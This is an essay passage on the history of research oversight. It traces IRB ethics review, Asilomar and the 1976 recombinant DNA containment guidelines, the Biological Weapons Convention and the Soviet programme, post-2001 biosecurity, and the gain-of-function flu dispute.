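The board does not have to decide whether a society should use cells from human embryos, or how much it should spend on this disease. The rules discourage such questions. Under federal regulations in force since 1981, boards should not count the long-range effects of applying new knowledge, such as effects on public policy, among the risks of a study.

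### What the system achieved and what it leaves out

Consent and prior review became standard legal requirements. The health department and the Food and Drug Administration issued regulations based on the Belmont principles in 1981, and in 1991 most other federal agencies that fund research on people adopted the same core rules. The principles are still in use, and the Harvard Law School Project on Disability restated them in simple words in its *Belmont Report Plain Language Summary* (2026). A study like Tuskegee would now be illegal from the start. No one can count the abuses that review has prevented, because researchers who expect a refusal don't submit their plans. The rules have also left hard cases unresolved, as *Ethics and Clinical Research* (Jones, Grady and Lederer, 2016) observed on the fiftieth anniversary of Beecher's article.

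The system protects identifiable people who take part in a study, so it is poorly suited to addressing harms to anyone else. Evans gives the example of a trial of cochlear implants, devices that give some deaf people a sense of sound. A critic might worry that such research leads society to value deaf people less. A board could consider this only as a harm to an individual subject, which makes it a weak objection. Changes to human heredity raise the same problem. According to Evans, the best objection bioethicists could find within the principles, apart from safety, was that people who do not yet exist have not consented.

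Boards also judge one study at a time, so hundreds of them can each approve a reasonable experiment and together help establish a technology that nobody decided to have.

The national commission rarely rejected a whole technology either. Congress had asked it to study psychosurgery (brain surgery meant to change behaviour or emotions), which many critics wanted to ban. In 1977 the commissioners recommended allowing it under safeguards. Congress had also stopped the health department from funding most research on living fetuses until the commission gave its advice, and the commissioners replaced that ban with conditions. The commissioners may have been right in both cases, but the ban came from elected politicians, and the ethicists said how the work could continue. The historian Charles Rosenberg wrote in *Meanings, Policies, and Medicine* (1999) that bioethics had "taken up residence in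 the belly of the medical whale".

Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist, defended the field in *Review of John H. Evans, Playing God?* (2003), arguing that bioethicists debate ultimate ends almost endlessly in books, lectures and newspapers. In his view, Evans could call their arguments thin only because he did not count people who argued about ends as bioethicists. That excluded Ramsey and Fletcher, whom most bioethicists regard as founders. Wolpe also doubted that the commission had invented a new way of reasoning, because the commission's language was close to that of the Nuremberg Code, the rules that judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors. He thought that public commissions in a liberal democracy should leave ultimate ends to churches, newspapers and conversations "around watercoolers".

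Wolpe's point about definitions is good, and it limits Evans's thesis to official bioethics, where the evidence for it is strong. Wolpe's argument about democracy is less complete. A commission that recommended a national purpose would indeed be presumptuous. But if churches and newspapers reached a view about heritable changes, someone would still have to write it into law. Congress could do that, as the limit on fetal research showed, but a review board could not.

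### The British comparison

In Britain, exposing similar abuses was not enough to create a new profession. In 1967 the physician Maurice Pappworth published *Human Guinea Pigs*, which described many dangerous experiments in British and American hospitals. The Royal College of Physicians recommended ethics committees that year, and hospitals set them up, but doctors kept control. In the 1970s most British doctors saw ethics as a way to make better decisions and outside ethicists as an American trend.

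Outsiders gained influence over British medicine in the 1980s. The lawyer Ian Kennedy called for more public control over medicine in his 1980 Reith Lectures on BBC radio, and Margaret Thatcher's government wanted to reduce the power of the old professions. In 1982 it asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee on test-tube babies and embryo research. Warnock did not believe that philosophers should settle public policy, and her committee did not derive its advice from a list of principles. In its 1984 report, the committee wrote that people wanted "some barriers that are not to be crossed" and proposed a ban on keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days, a limit that falls shortly before the first trace of the future spinal cord appears.

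Parliament enacted this in 1990 and created an authority to license clinics and laboratories. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The rise and fall and rise again of bioethics* credits Warnock with a hard-headed sense of what it would take to pass the bill. The law also barred clinics from altering the genes of an embryo meant for treatment.

The British case supports part of Evans's account. Once ministers were the ones seeking advice, they needed a rule that officials could apply, and a 14-day limit is very easy to apply. But Britain adopted that limit without principlism or a large profession of bioethicists, and its Parliament prohibited things that American commissions allowed under conditions. Evans attributes the American preference for fixed principles partly to citizens' unusual distrust of officials who use their own judgement.

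### *Splicing Life* and the genome project

The thick debate, about what ends genetic engineering should serve, returned briefly in June 1980. The US Supreme Court had just ruled that a company could patent a living bacterium, and the leaders of Protestant, Jewish and Catholic organisations warned President Carter in a letter that genetic engineering was bringing a new era of fundamental danger. They asked who would decide how to use it, and for whose good. A second national bioethics commission, known as the President's Commission, took up the question and published *Splicing Life* in November 1982.

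The commissioners asked theologians what it would mean to "play God" with genes, and concluded that the phrase expressed concern about responsibility and unforeseen consequences but was not a reason to forbid the work. They saw treatment of a patient's own body cells as similar to other new therapies, urged more caution about changes that would pass to children, and recommended that a public body monitor the work. Evans calls this episode a "'Neutral' Triumph of Formal Rationality", his term for thin argument. That is a little harsh, because the theologians they consulted had not asked for a ban. But the churches had asked who should control the technology, and the commissioners mostly answered by discussing which uses were acceptable.

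The commission closed in March 1983, and bioethicists soon found a new source of funding in the Human Genome Project, the effort to sequence all human DNA. In 1988 James Watson, the first head of the NIH's part of the project, announced that he would spend about 3 per cent of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions. The share later rose to 5 per cent, which Congress made the legal minimum in 1993. No technology programme had ever funded so much study of its own consequences. The Air Force had paid RAND to improve its plans, but had no comparable budget for studying whether to bomb cities.

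Most of the grants went to questions such as genetic privacy, fair access to tests, and whether insurers or employers might misuse the results. This work was useful, and in 2008 Congress barred health insurers and employers from discriminating based on genetic information, though patients' groups had also campaigned for the law. The researchers had no authority over the genome project, which was already under way when the first grants were awarded in 1990.

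## Recombinant DNA and the laboratory safety rules, 1973–2025

Bioethics was already becoming a profession when biologists called for a pause in gene splicing in July 1974. Recombinant DNA still got a safety regime, largely because the biologists who raised the alarm mostly feared infection and turned to their own funder.

### From one experiment to a worldwide pause

In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in laboratory animals, into *E. coli*. His student Janet Mertz described the plan on a summer course, where it alarmed the cancer researcher Robert Pollack, who thought escaped bacteria might carry cancer genes into people. Berg was indignant but dropped the experiment. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Mertz also worried that success could be a step towards eugenics.

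Pollack's worry was much easier to act on. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, explains that many of the people splicing DNA had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and knew little about avoiding infecting themselves. Microbiologists knew how to protect themselves, and the National Cancer Institute already had three levels of precaution for work with tumour viruses. Nobody had a comparable procedure for deciding whether a technique might one day be used to redesign people. Bioethicists were developing rules for research on human subjects, but experiments on bacteria had no human subjects to give or refuse consent.

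Berg was aware of the wider questions. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes his correspondence with the bioethicist Leon Kass when Berg was starting to think about cloning and genetic engineering. The press was discussing these questions too. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* cites a medical magazine that tried in May 1973 to reassure readers about "human genetic engineering", a term that many scientists disliked.

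In 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, made splicing DNA far simpler. When Boyer described the work at a private conference in June, someone remarked that researchers could now join any DNA they liked. The chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, set aside half an hour to discuss the work on the last morning, after many people had left. Those who remained agreed to send a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. Only a slim majority wanted to publish the letter, which appeared in *Science* that September.

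The Academy turned to Berg, who met seven colleagues for a day in April 1974. Some of them thought a call for a pause would infringe scientists' right to choose their own experiments. The group agreed to hold off on experiments that spread toxin or antibiotic-resistance genes and on those that used animal viruses. They could not agree about experiments with random pieces of animal DNA, so their July letter urged other scientists only to think carefully before doing those. Their nearest precedent was the physicists' 1940 agreement to withhold results on fission.

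As far as anyone knows, every laboratory observed the pause, though it did not depend entirely on scientists' consciences. In Britain, where smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people, the Medical Research Council in effect banned the experiments that Berg's group had listed. One American company enclosed a notice with its enzymes telling customers not to use them for such work.

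### Four days at Asilomar

About 140 researchers met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, along with 16 journalists and a few lawyers. The organisers chose them largely by asking people they knew. They also invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist who belonged to Science for the People, a group of radical scientists. Beckwith could not come and suggested a younger member of the group, but the organisers declined because they wanted senior scientists.

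They also limited the agenda. David Baltimore reminded participants at the start that they were there to discuss hazards, and that biological warfare and the question of whether to do the research at all were outside their task.

Even so, they struggled to agree. Some feared the pause would become a permanent ban if they called any experiment dangerous. Others feared governments would step in if scientists seemed careless. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter and now regretted it, wanted to resume work with or without guidelines, and complained that nobody could measure the risks.

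Berg later said that the debate turned when someone suggested grading the experiments. Participants no longer had to choose between stopping all the experiments and allowing them all. The working group on plasmids, for example, proposed six classes, ranging from experiments with known and insignificant hazards to those that nobody should do for now. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, argued for breeding bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. But Andrew Lewis, a virologist who had made hybrid viruses and worried about sending samples to careless colleagues, wanted more data before any work resumed.

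On the last evening, the lawyers explained that scientists could be personally liable if an accident hurt someone, which, as Berg recalled, "put the fear of God into the audience". Alexander Capron, a law professor who later directed the staff that produced *Splicing Life*, told the scientists, "This group is not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments." He said that decision belonged to society.

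The talk of liability gave scientists a selfish reason to want an agreed standard of care, but Capron's argument implied that someone other than the scientists should set it. The organisers stayed up most of the night writing a standard, and nearly everyone approved it in the morning. Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against it, according to Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015).

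The vote had no legal force. It mattered because the NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, meeting in San Francisco immediately afterwards, recommended the Asilomar rules as a stopgap, and the NIH accepted the recommendation.

### How containment worked

The permanent guidelines of June 1976 relied on two kinds of barrier. Physical containment kept organisms inside the laboratory, at four levels:

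- P1 meant ordinary good practice in microbiology.
- P2 added precautions such as avoiding sprays of fine droplets.
- P3 required a laboratory with lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so that air flowed in and not out.
- P4 required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out, as for the most dangerous known germs.

Biological containment meant using organisms that would probably die if they escaped. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which seldom settles in the human gut. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the strain or the DNA carrier until no more than about one in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. EK3 systems had to pass further tests in animals. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) reports that by January 1977 the NIH had certified a few EK2 systems but no EK3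 systems.

Each barrier was a backup for the other. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product of their separate chances of failure, so two imperfect barriers can be better than one very good one. But a careless worker could defeat both, for instance by letting a hardier strain contaminate the culture and then spilling it.

Each experiment needed a level of each kind. For a "shotgun" experiment, in which researchers break up an organism's whole DNA and put the random pieces into *E. coli*, the main requirements were:

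| Source of the DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys, apes and humans | P4, or P3 with the stronger biological level | EK2 with P4, or EK3 with P3 |
| Other mammals and birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Harmless plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that swap genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 | EK1 |

DNA from humans and other primates ranked highest because it might contain hidden viruses able to infect people, or genes that would work in the human body. This ranking was reasonable guesswork, and the Congressional Research Service (1982) described the Asilomar standards as based on "perceived hypothetical risk".

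A researcher in 1977 who wanted to find the chicken gene for an egg-white protein would first have checked the list of forbidden experiments. It covered genes from dangerous germs, genes for powerful toxins and any deliberate release of a recombinant organism, but not chicken DNA. Because her plan was a shotgun experiment with bird DNA, she would have needed P3 and EK2 containment. In practice, P3 meant a low-pressure laboratory with safety cabinets, and EK2 meant using one of the few weakened strains that the NIH had certified.

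She could reduce these requirements by purifying the DNA first. If the piece she wanted made up at least 99 per cent of the sample, and she had evidence that it contained no harmful genes, she could lower either requirement by one level, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Or she could do the shotgun experiment under full precautions, pick out the bacteria that carried the egg-white gene, and show that they were harmless. She could then work with them at P2 and EK1.

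In her grant application, she had to estimate the hazard and describe the precautions. A committee at her university would inspect the laboratory and certify that it met the standard, and the scientists who reviewed the application for the NIH would check her estimate. If she had wanted the same gene from a monkey, she would have needed a P4 laboratory, because no EK3 system existed. Very few such laboratories existed.

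Nowhere in this process did anyone ask whether the gene was worth finding, except in the ordinary scientific review of her grant.

### Who wrote the rules

The NIH committee took over a year to turn the Asilomar statement into guidelines. David Hogness, a Stanford biochemist who worked with recombinant DNA and had signed the 1974 letter, led the work on the first draft. The committee produced a version in July 1975, but most of the critics who wrote in thought it was too lax. A second group, led by the biologist Elizabeth Kutter, revised it, and in December the committee compared three versions line by line and voted on each item. The result was stricter than the scientists at Asilomar had recommended, as NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* states.

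Bioethicists became involved at this point. In February 1976 the NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, called a public meeting to ask whether the draft struck a fair balance between safety and scientific freedom. Peterson lists Daniel Callahan of the Hastings Center and LeRoy Walters of the Kennedy Institute among Fredrickson's advisers, together with a judge, a student and a consumer advocate. Walters later joined the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. The ethicists had a say, but by then the question was how strict the containment should be.

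At first the guidelines bound only people who took NIH money. By early 1977 several other agencies, including the Defense Department, had applied them to their own grantees. Companies could still ignore them, which was the strongest argument for a law.

### Cambridge and Congress

The first serious challenge came from the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting the university, warned of incurable diseases and monsters. On 23 June 1976, the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the council held a hearing that ran until one in the morning. Two weeks later it voted for a three-month moratorium and a review board of local residents.

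The board included a nun, an engineer and a community activist. Its members visited laboratories, heard more than 100 hours of testimony and staged a debate between Baltimore and George Wald, another Nobel laureate, who opposed the research. They then recommended allowing the research to proceed. In early 1977 Cambridge became the first American city to pass a law on recombinant DNA, which essentially made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies. The National Library of Medicine states that none of the proposed legal controls became law, which is correct for Congress, but Cambridge was an exception.

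The Cambridge board's decision poses a problem for both sides of the later argument about Asilomar. The board showed that lay people could understand a technical question and reach a sensible decision, which many scientists had doubted, but its decision was much the same as the scientists' own.

In Congress, Representative Richard Ottinger proposed fines of up to $50,000 and prison for breaking the guidelines. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission of 11 members, most of them not scientists, to license laboratories. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills. Berg, who had started the debate, travelled the country arguing against regulation and told Congress that rules on the content of research would discourage young scientists.

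The scientists' lobbying worked partly because the evidence was changing. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that nobody was likely to turn K-12 into an epidemic strain by accident. Wallace Rowe, a virologist on the NIH committee, and his colleagues then ran the kind of experiment that had worried Pollack. They put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and found that the bacteria were far less likely to infect mice than the virus itself. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill, and none of the others passed.

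### Relaxation and gene therapy

The NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level. The guidelines remained mandatory, though Distillations wrongly states that they became "nonmandatory" in 1981. Baltimore and a colleague proposed making them voluntary, but the committee rejected the idea in 1982. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) states that every institution with NIH funding for recombinant DNA research must still comply. Some experiments still need approval from the NIH and from the university's biosafety committee before they start.

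As laboratory safety became routine, the NIH committee took up gene therapy, the treatment of disease by putting genes into a patient's cells, and with it the monitoring that *Splicing Life* had recommended. Walters chaired the group that drew up questions for researchers, and the committee debated proposed trials in public. It had become something of an ethics committee as well as a safety committee, although it refused to consider genetic changes that patients would pass to their children.

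Researchers also needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and many saw no reason for two reviews. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) records that in July 1996 the NIH proposed to abolish the committee and leave approval to the FDA. By November the NIH planned instead to keep the committee, with 15 members rather than 25, and to hold regular conferences on gene therapy policy. The committee lost its power of approval in 1997. In 2019 the NIH stopped reviewing individual trials and gave the committee a new name and a broader role.

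Public review had not been a reliable safeguard. In 1995 the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee approved the gene therapy trial in which Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in 1999. After his death the NIH found that researchers running similar trials had not promptly reported most of the serious side effects. The FDA, which also oversaw the trial, did not prevent the death either, so the case does not show that a single review would have been enough.

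### Did the rules keep people safe?

No known epidemic or environmental disaster has come from a recombinant organism. In 1978 Berg drafted a letter pointing out that more than 250 studies had shown no sign of harm. Meanwhile an industry grew up around the technology. Boyer cofounded Genentech in 1976, and its share price doubled on its first day of trading in October 1980. Recombinant bacteria now make much of the world's insulin.

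The rules may have had little to do with this safety record. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) explained why most escaped bacteria would probably die out. Foreign genes are usually a burden, so bacteria that carry them should grow more slowly. If such bacteria made up 90 per cent of a population but grew 10 per cent more slowly than their natural rivals, they would fall to about one in a million after a little over 200 generations. At one generation an hour, this would take less than ten days. Scientists have since learned that genes often move between species in nature, so the new combinations were less unusual than they seemed.

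The record after 1980 is better evidence, because laboratories did many more experiments behind much weaker barriers and still no disaster followed. If strict containment had been preventing accidents, relaxing it should have caused at least a few. However, the NIH kept tight controls on the most dangerous work, such as cloning genes for lethal toxins, so the good record is mostly evidence about ordinary experiments. Better laboratory habits probably helped too. Grace notes that Berg and the geneticist George Church both count these habits among Asilomar's most important results. They are useful against natural germs whether or not gene splicing is dangerous.

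Low underlying risk therefore probably explains most of the record. Watson's conclusion that scientists should be ashamed of the moratorium is too harsh, because nobody had done the decisive experiments in 1975, and the rules gave scientists time to do them while delaying some research by a few years. The guidelines were also easy to loosen, because the organisers had planned from the start for the risks to turn out smaller than they feared.

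### What Asilomar left out

Senator Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." This was not quite fair, since 16 journalists attended Asilomar, but historians and social scientists have broadened his complaint. Charles Weiner, a historian who interviewed many of the participants, argued that scientists kept control of the problem and left little room for the public by defining it as laboratory safety. *CRISPR Democracy*, a 2015 article by Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha in *Issues in Science and Technology*, made a similar case when biologists were proposing Asilomar as a model for gene editing. It argued that scientists had first narrowed the question to the risks they knew best and then treated wider objections as ignorance.

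Participants at the 1975 Asilomar conference left aside the ethics of altering people, who would own the technology, and what it would do to farmers and food supplies. They also left out release into the environment, which they did not think they could assess, and the 1976 guidelines banned it. When American regulators later allowed field releases, activists had to sue to obtain the environmental reviews that the law required. Shobita Parthasarathy, a policy scholar, says that countries in the Global South saw the dangers differently and that Western scientists dismissed their concerns (Ford School of Public Policy, *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South*, 2025).

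Berg defended the narrow agenda for the rest of his life, arguing that safety was the urgent question in 1975 and that most of the other issues were still remote. In 2008 he wrote that the meeting had allowed geneticists "to push research to its limits without endangering public health". Jasanoff and her colleagues criticized that sentence because it implies that scientists may do any research that does not make people ill.

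Berg's defence is good for human genetic engineering. The first approved gene therapy trial was 15 years away, and the conference's four days were hardly enough to settle even containment. The participants also knew that their rules were incomplete. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues warned in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) that serious problems might arise once industry, medicine and agriculture used the methods on a large scale.

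His defence is much weaker on ownership. Stanford and the University of California had already applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique. The biologist and historian Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that Berg was horrified to learn this a few weeks before the meeting. The participants did not discuss it. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out, self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich quickly. The patent earned the two universities more than $200 million. Nothing suggests that money shaped the containment levels, and Cohen, who stood to gain, voted against the statement. But the public had good reason to want to know about the patent application, and some of the people asking for its trust knew about it and did not disclose it.

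In an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Hurlbut has since argued that self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but created distrust in the long run. The fate of the bills in Congress supports the first claim well. The second is harder to show because distrust had other sources. Europeans' hostility to modified crops, for example, also owed a good deal to food scandals and dislike of the companies that sold the seeds.

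### The 2025 anniversary meeting

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for an anniversary conference, the Spirit of Asilomar. Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, and Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, organised it with the Science History Institute. They tried to correct the narrow guest list of the original 1975 meeting. Social scientists, activists, artists and members of Indigenous groups came, and a fifth of the participants were younger researchers.

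Because the participants represented so many interests, they drafted separate "entreaties", or requests for consideration, instead of attempting a single statement, and spent about three months revising them. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that 27 won the support of at least 10 per cent of attendees, the threshold for publication. One condemns biological weapons. Another proposes a way to assess the release of modified organisms into the environment, a subject the 1975 scientists had put off. A third suggests access levels, modelled on laboratory containment levels, for the data used for biological AI models.

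An entreaty needed only about 30 supporters, so none of them represents the view of the whole meeting the way the 1975 statement did. No funding agency was prepared to make the entreaties conditions for a grant, either. On some subjects the entreaties could only set out both sides, as with the two on using genetic engineering for conservation, including attempts to revive extinct animals.

Cobb, who took part, noticed that participants said little about experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, although these were on the agenda, and nothing about gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. Nobody debated human genetic engineering either. The organisers had excluded that subject in 1975 but not in 2025, by which time it had its own summits.

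## Biological weapons, the 1972 convention and biosecurity

Diplomats had already written the 1972 convention against biological weapons when biologists drew up their laboratory rules in 1975. The convention covered deliberate acts by governments, and laboratory safety committees dealt with accidents in research. Nobody was responsible for detecting governments that violated the convention, or for stopping legitimate experiments whose results could help someone kill people.

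### Nixon's renunciation

The United States had developed biological weapons since the Second World War. By 1969 the Vietnam War had made the programme a political liability, and in April Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked for a review because he expected more criticism. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) contains the declassified papers, which show that Nixon's civilian advisers largely agreed. A panel of science advisers had already recommended giving up offensive biological weapons and destroying the stocks. Laird wanted to keep only research for defence and for protection against technological surprise, and State Department officials recommended backing him.

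Arms controllers helped make the case against biological weapons. Morton Halperin, who had written *Strategy and Arms Control* with Schelling, now worked for Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. The U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* lists a five-page overview of the subject that Halperin wrote for Kissinger. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Kissinger's, sent him papers arguing that the weapons were very risky and not much use.

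Meselson had worked for the arms control agency in 1963 and visited Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons centre. An officer there told him that biological weapons were attractive because they were much cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson thought this was a reason to stop developing them, because a rich country with a nuclear arsenal had nothing to gain from pioneering a cheap substitute that poorer countries could copy.

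Nixon announced the end of the offensive programme at Fort Detrick on 25 November 1969. He reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that if anyone used germs against the United States, it would reply with nuclear weapons. The renunciation therefore depended partly on deterrence, and the armed forces gave up little that they valued. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits Meselson alone with persuading Nixon to give up toxins, the poisons that living things produce, a few months later. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought only one of the toxins they held was worth further research, so Meselson had little resistance to overcome.

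### What the convention bans

Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons separate from any on chemical weapons. The Soviet Union and many neutral states wanted one treaty to cover both, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The Soviet Union changed its position in 1971, and governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of biological weapons in war but allowed countries to own them. The 1972 convention bans developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring and transferring them. *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament* (Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky, 1991) calls it "a true disarmament treaty" because it aims to eliminate a whole class of weapon. More than 180 states have joined.

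The 1972 convention's ban depends on purpose, so a country may keep any pathogen if the type and quantity are justified by protective or other peaceful work. This is reasonable, because vaccine researchers need pathogens to work with. But an inspector who found a tank of dangerous bacteria would have to work out what it was for. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 addressed the same difficulty with uranium plants by proposing international ownership. No international authority could own the world's microbes, and nobody could count them by satellite, as negotiators counted missile launchers.

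The convention does not provide for inspections. Members can consult each other or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action. MIT Technology Review's *Rewriting Life* reports that the treaty has come to be seen as little more than a gentleman's agreement. The Soviet Union would not have accepted inspectors on its territory, and Western governments did not insist, because they considered the weapons to have little military value. The United States had already given up its own, so it thought it had little to lose if another country cheated. This reasoning was sound only if other governments agreed that the weapons were useless.

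### The Soviet programme

Soviet leaders didn't agree. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* recounts that they began massively expanding their programme just as they signed the convention. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and continued into the 1990s.

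The organisers of Asilomar knew that many participants were worried about weapons. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists came together to set biosafety standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that the organisers feared an alarmist debate and justified leaving the subject out by pointing to the convention, which did not come into force until the month after the meeting. The Soviet Union sent three scientists, whom Cobb describes as affable and involved in the secret programme.

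A debate about weapons at Asilomar would hardly have exposed them, since none of them would have confessed. Leaving weapons out of the discussion did more damage afterwards. Safety committees learned to ask how securely a laboratory would hold an organism, but had no reason to ask who might want it as a weapon, so the biologists best able to recognise a weapons programme were not looking for one.

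Private contacts between scientists, which had helped produce the limits on missile defence, failed in the case of biological weapons. *Meeting of the Delegations of the U.S. National Academy of Sciences* records that Joshua Lederberg led an American group to Moscow in October 1986 to discuss the control of these weapons. Their hosts received them at the Shemyakin Institute, whose director, Yuri Ovchinnikov, had urged Soviet leaders in the early 1970s to apply molecular biology to weapons.

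In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union, which was violating the convention, blamed tainted meat, and for years in the 1980s Meselson found that account plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city, mapped where the victims had been, and settled the question by showing that most of them had been downwind of the plant.

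Soviet officials suspected that the Americans were cheating too. Senate investigators revealed in 1975 that the CIA had secretly kept a small stock of germs and toxins in defiance of Nixon's order. Wampler thinks such revelations probably helped motivate the Soviet programme. They may have helped sustain it, but they came too late to explain why it expanded.

### The failed protocol and the talks of 2026

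In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a protocol to check compliance. The draft would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and factories, receive visitors there, and accept investigations when another member suspected a violation. The Bush administration rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials doubted the measures could verify compliance and feared they would expose trade secrets and hamper biodefence research.

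Their doubts about verification were reasonable. Visits to declared sites would not reveal a hidden one, and a government could explain away much of what inspectors saw. But supporters of the protocol mostly hoped to make cheating harder and riskier, which is a lower standard than proof. The objection about company secrets was weaker, because international inspectors had been visiting commercial chemical plants since 1997 under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Without enforcement, the biological convention had already failed to prevent systematic Soviet violations, as Tucker points out in *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol*.

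The convention's members made no progress on verification for two decades. In 2022 they created a working group to strengthen the convention, and it has drafted plans for one mechanism to review scientific developments and another to support cooperation in peaceful biology. After the group's August 2026 session, CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reported that 93.5 per cent of the draft text was marked green, for agreed, or yellow. Only five working days remained for negotiation. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

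Those last five days began on 7 December. In a video message, UN secretary-general António Guterres told delegates that the treaty still had no permanent body to assess new science and no means of verifying compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). An agreement would not bring in inspectors, because the August text only sets out what future discussions of verification might cover. If the talks fail, the 2027 review conference will have little to build on. Some delegates have already wondered whether a different forum would work better, and CBW Events suggests the 1925 Protocol.

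### Biosecurity after the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent them. He died before any trial, and some scientists still doubt that he did it. If the FBI was right, the killer worked in defensive research, which the convention permits, at a laboratory built to prevent accidents.

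Biosecurity is the effort to keep dangerous organisms and knowledge away from people who would misuse them, while biosafety protects people from accidents. The 2001 anthrax letters turned biosecurity from a minor specialism into a well-funded field. The NIH's annual spending on biodefence rose from under $100 million to more than $1 billion within two years, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for much of the policy research outside government. The funding also increased the number of laboratories and people handling dangerous germs.

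The field's founding document was *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, which a National Research Council committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink published in 2003. The committee studied dual-use research, which is legitimate work that someone could also use to do harm. It identified seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began, such as those that would show how to make a vaccine ineffective. Its members proposed to manage the risk without a new regulator. University biosafety committees, which the recombinant DNA rules had created, would look for possible misuse as well as accidents, and scientists and journal editors would decide what to publish.

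In 2004 the US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which could only advise. The government was much slower to adopt the advance review that Fink's committee wanted. Federal agencies had no common policy for reviewing dual-use research until 2012, and universities had none until 2014.

### The gain-of-function dispute

The delay mattered in 2011. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin had each made a form of bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. The NIH had funded both teams. Critics call this kind of work gain-of-function research, a loose term for experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities.

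In December 2011 the advisory board asked two journals to publish the conclusions without the full methods. But nobody had a workable way to give the details only to researchers who needed them. A meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO) favoured full publication, and in March 2012 the board reversed itself, unanimously on Kawaoka's revised paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence for his manuscript. Both papers appeared by the end of June. Because reviewers became involved only after the results existed, they could only decide whether to withhold them.

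Supporters of the research said it would help health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines. Opponents thought safer experiments could provide most of that knowledge. They disagreed most about the chance of an accident. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. They multiplied that chance by the likely death toll to get an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year. Fouchier answered that, with his laboratory's precautions, an infection that spread to others would happen less than once in 33 billion years, a rate more than three million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate for a pandemic.

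Fouchier's estimate is hard to believe, because it leaves little room for mistakes that nobody has thought of. Lipsitch and Inglesby relied on accident records from other laboratories, which might have been less careful than his. In the 1970s, biologists settled a similar argument by testing their engineered bacteria on mice, but nobody can run the decisive test on a flu virus that might cause a human pandemic.

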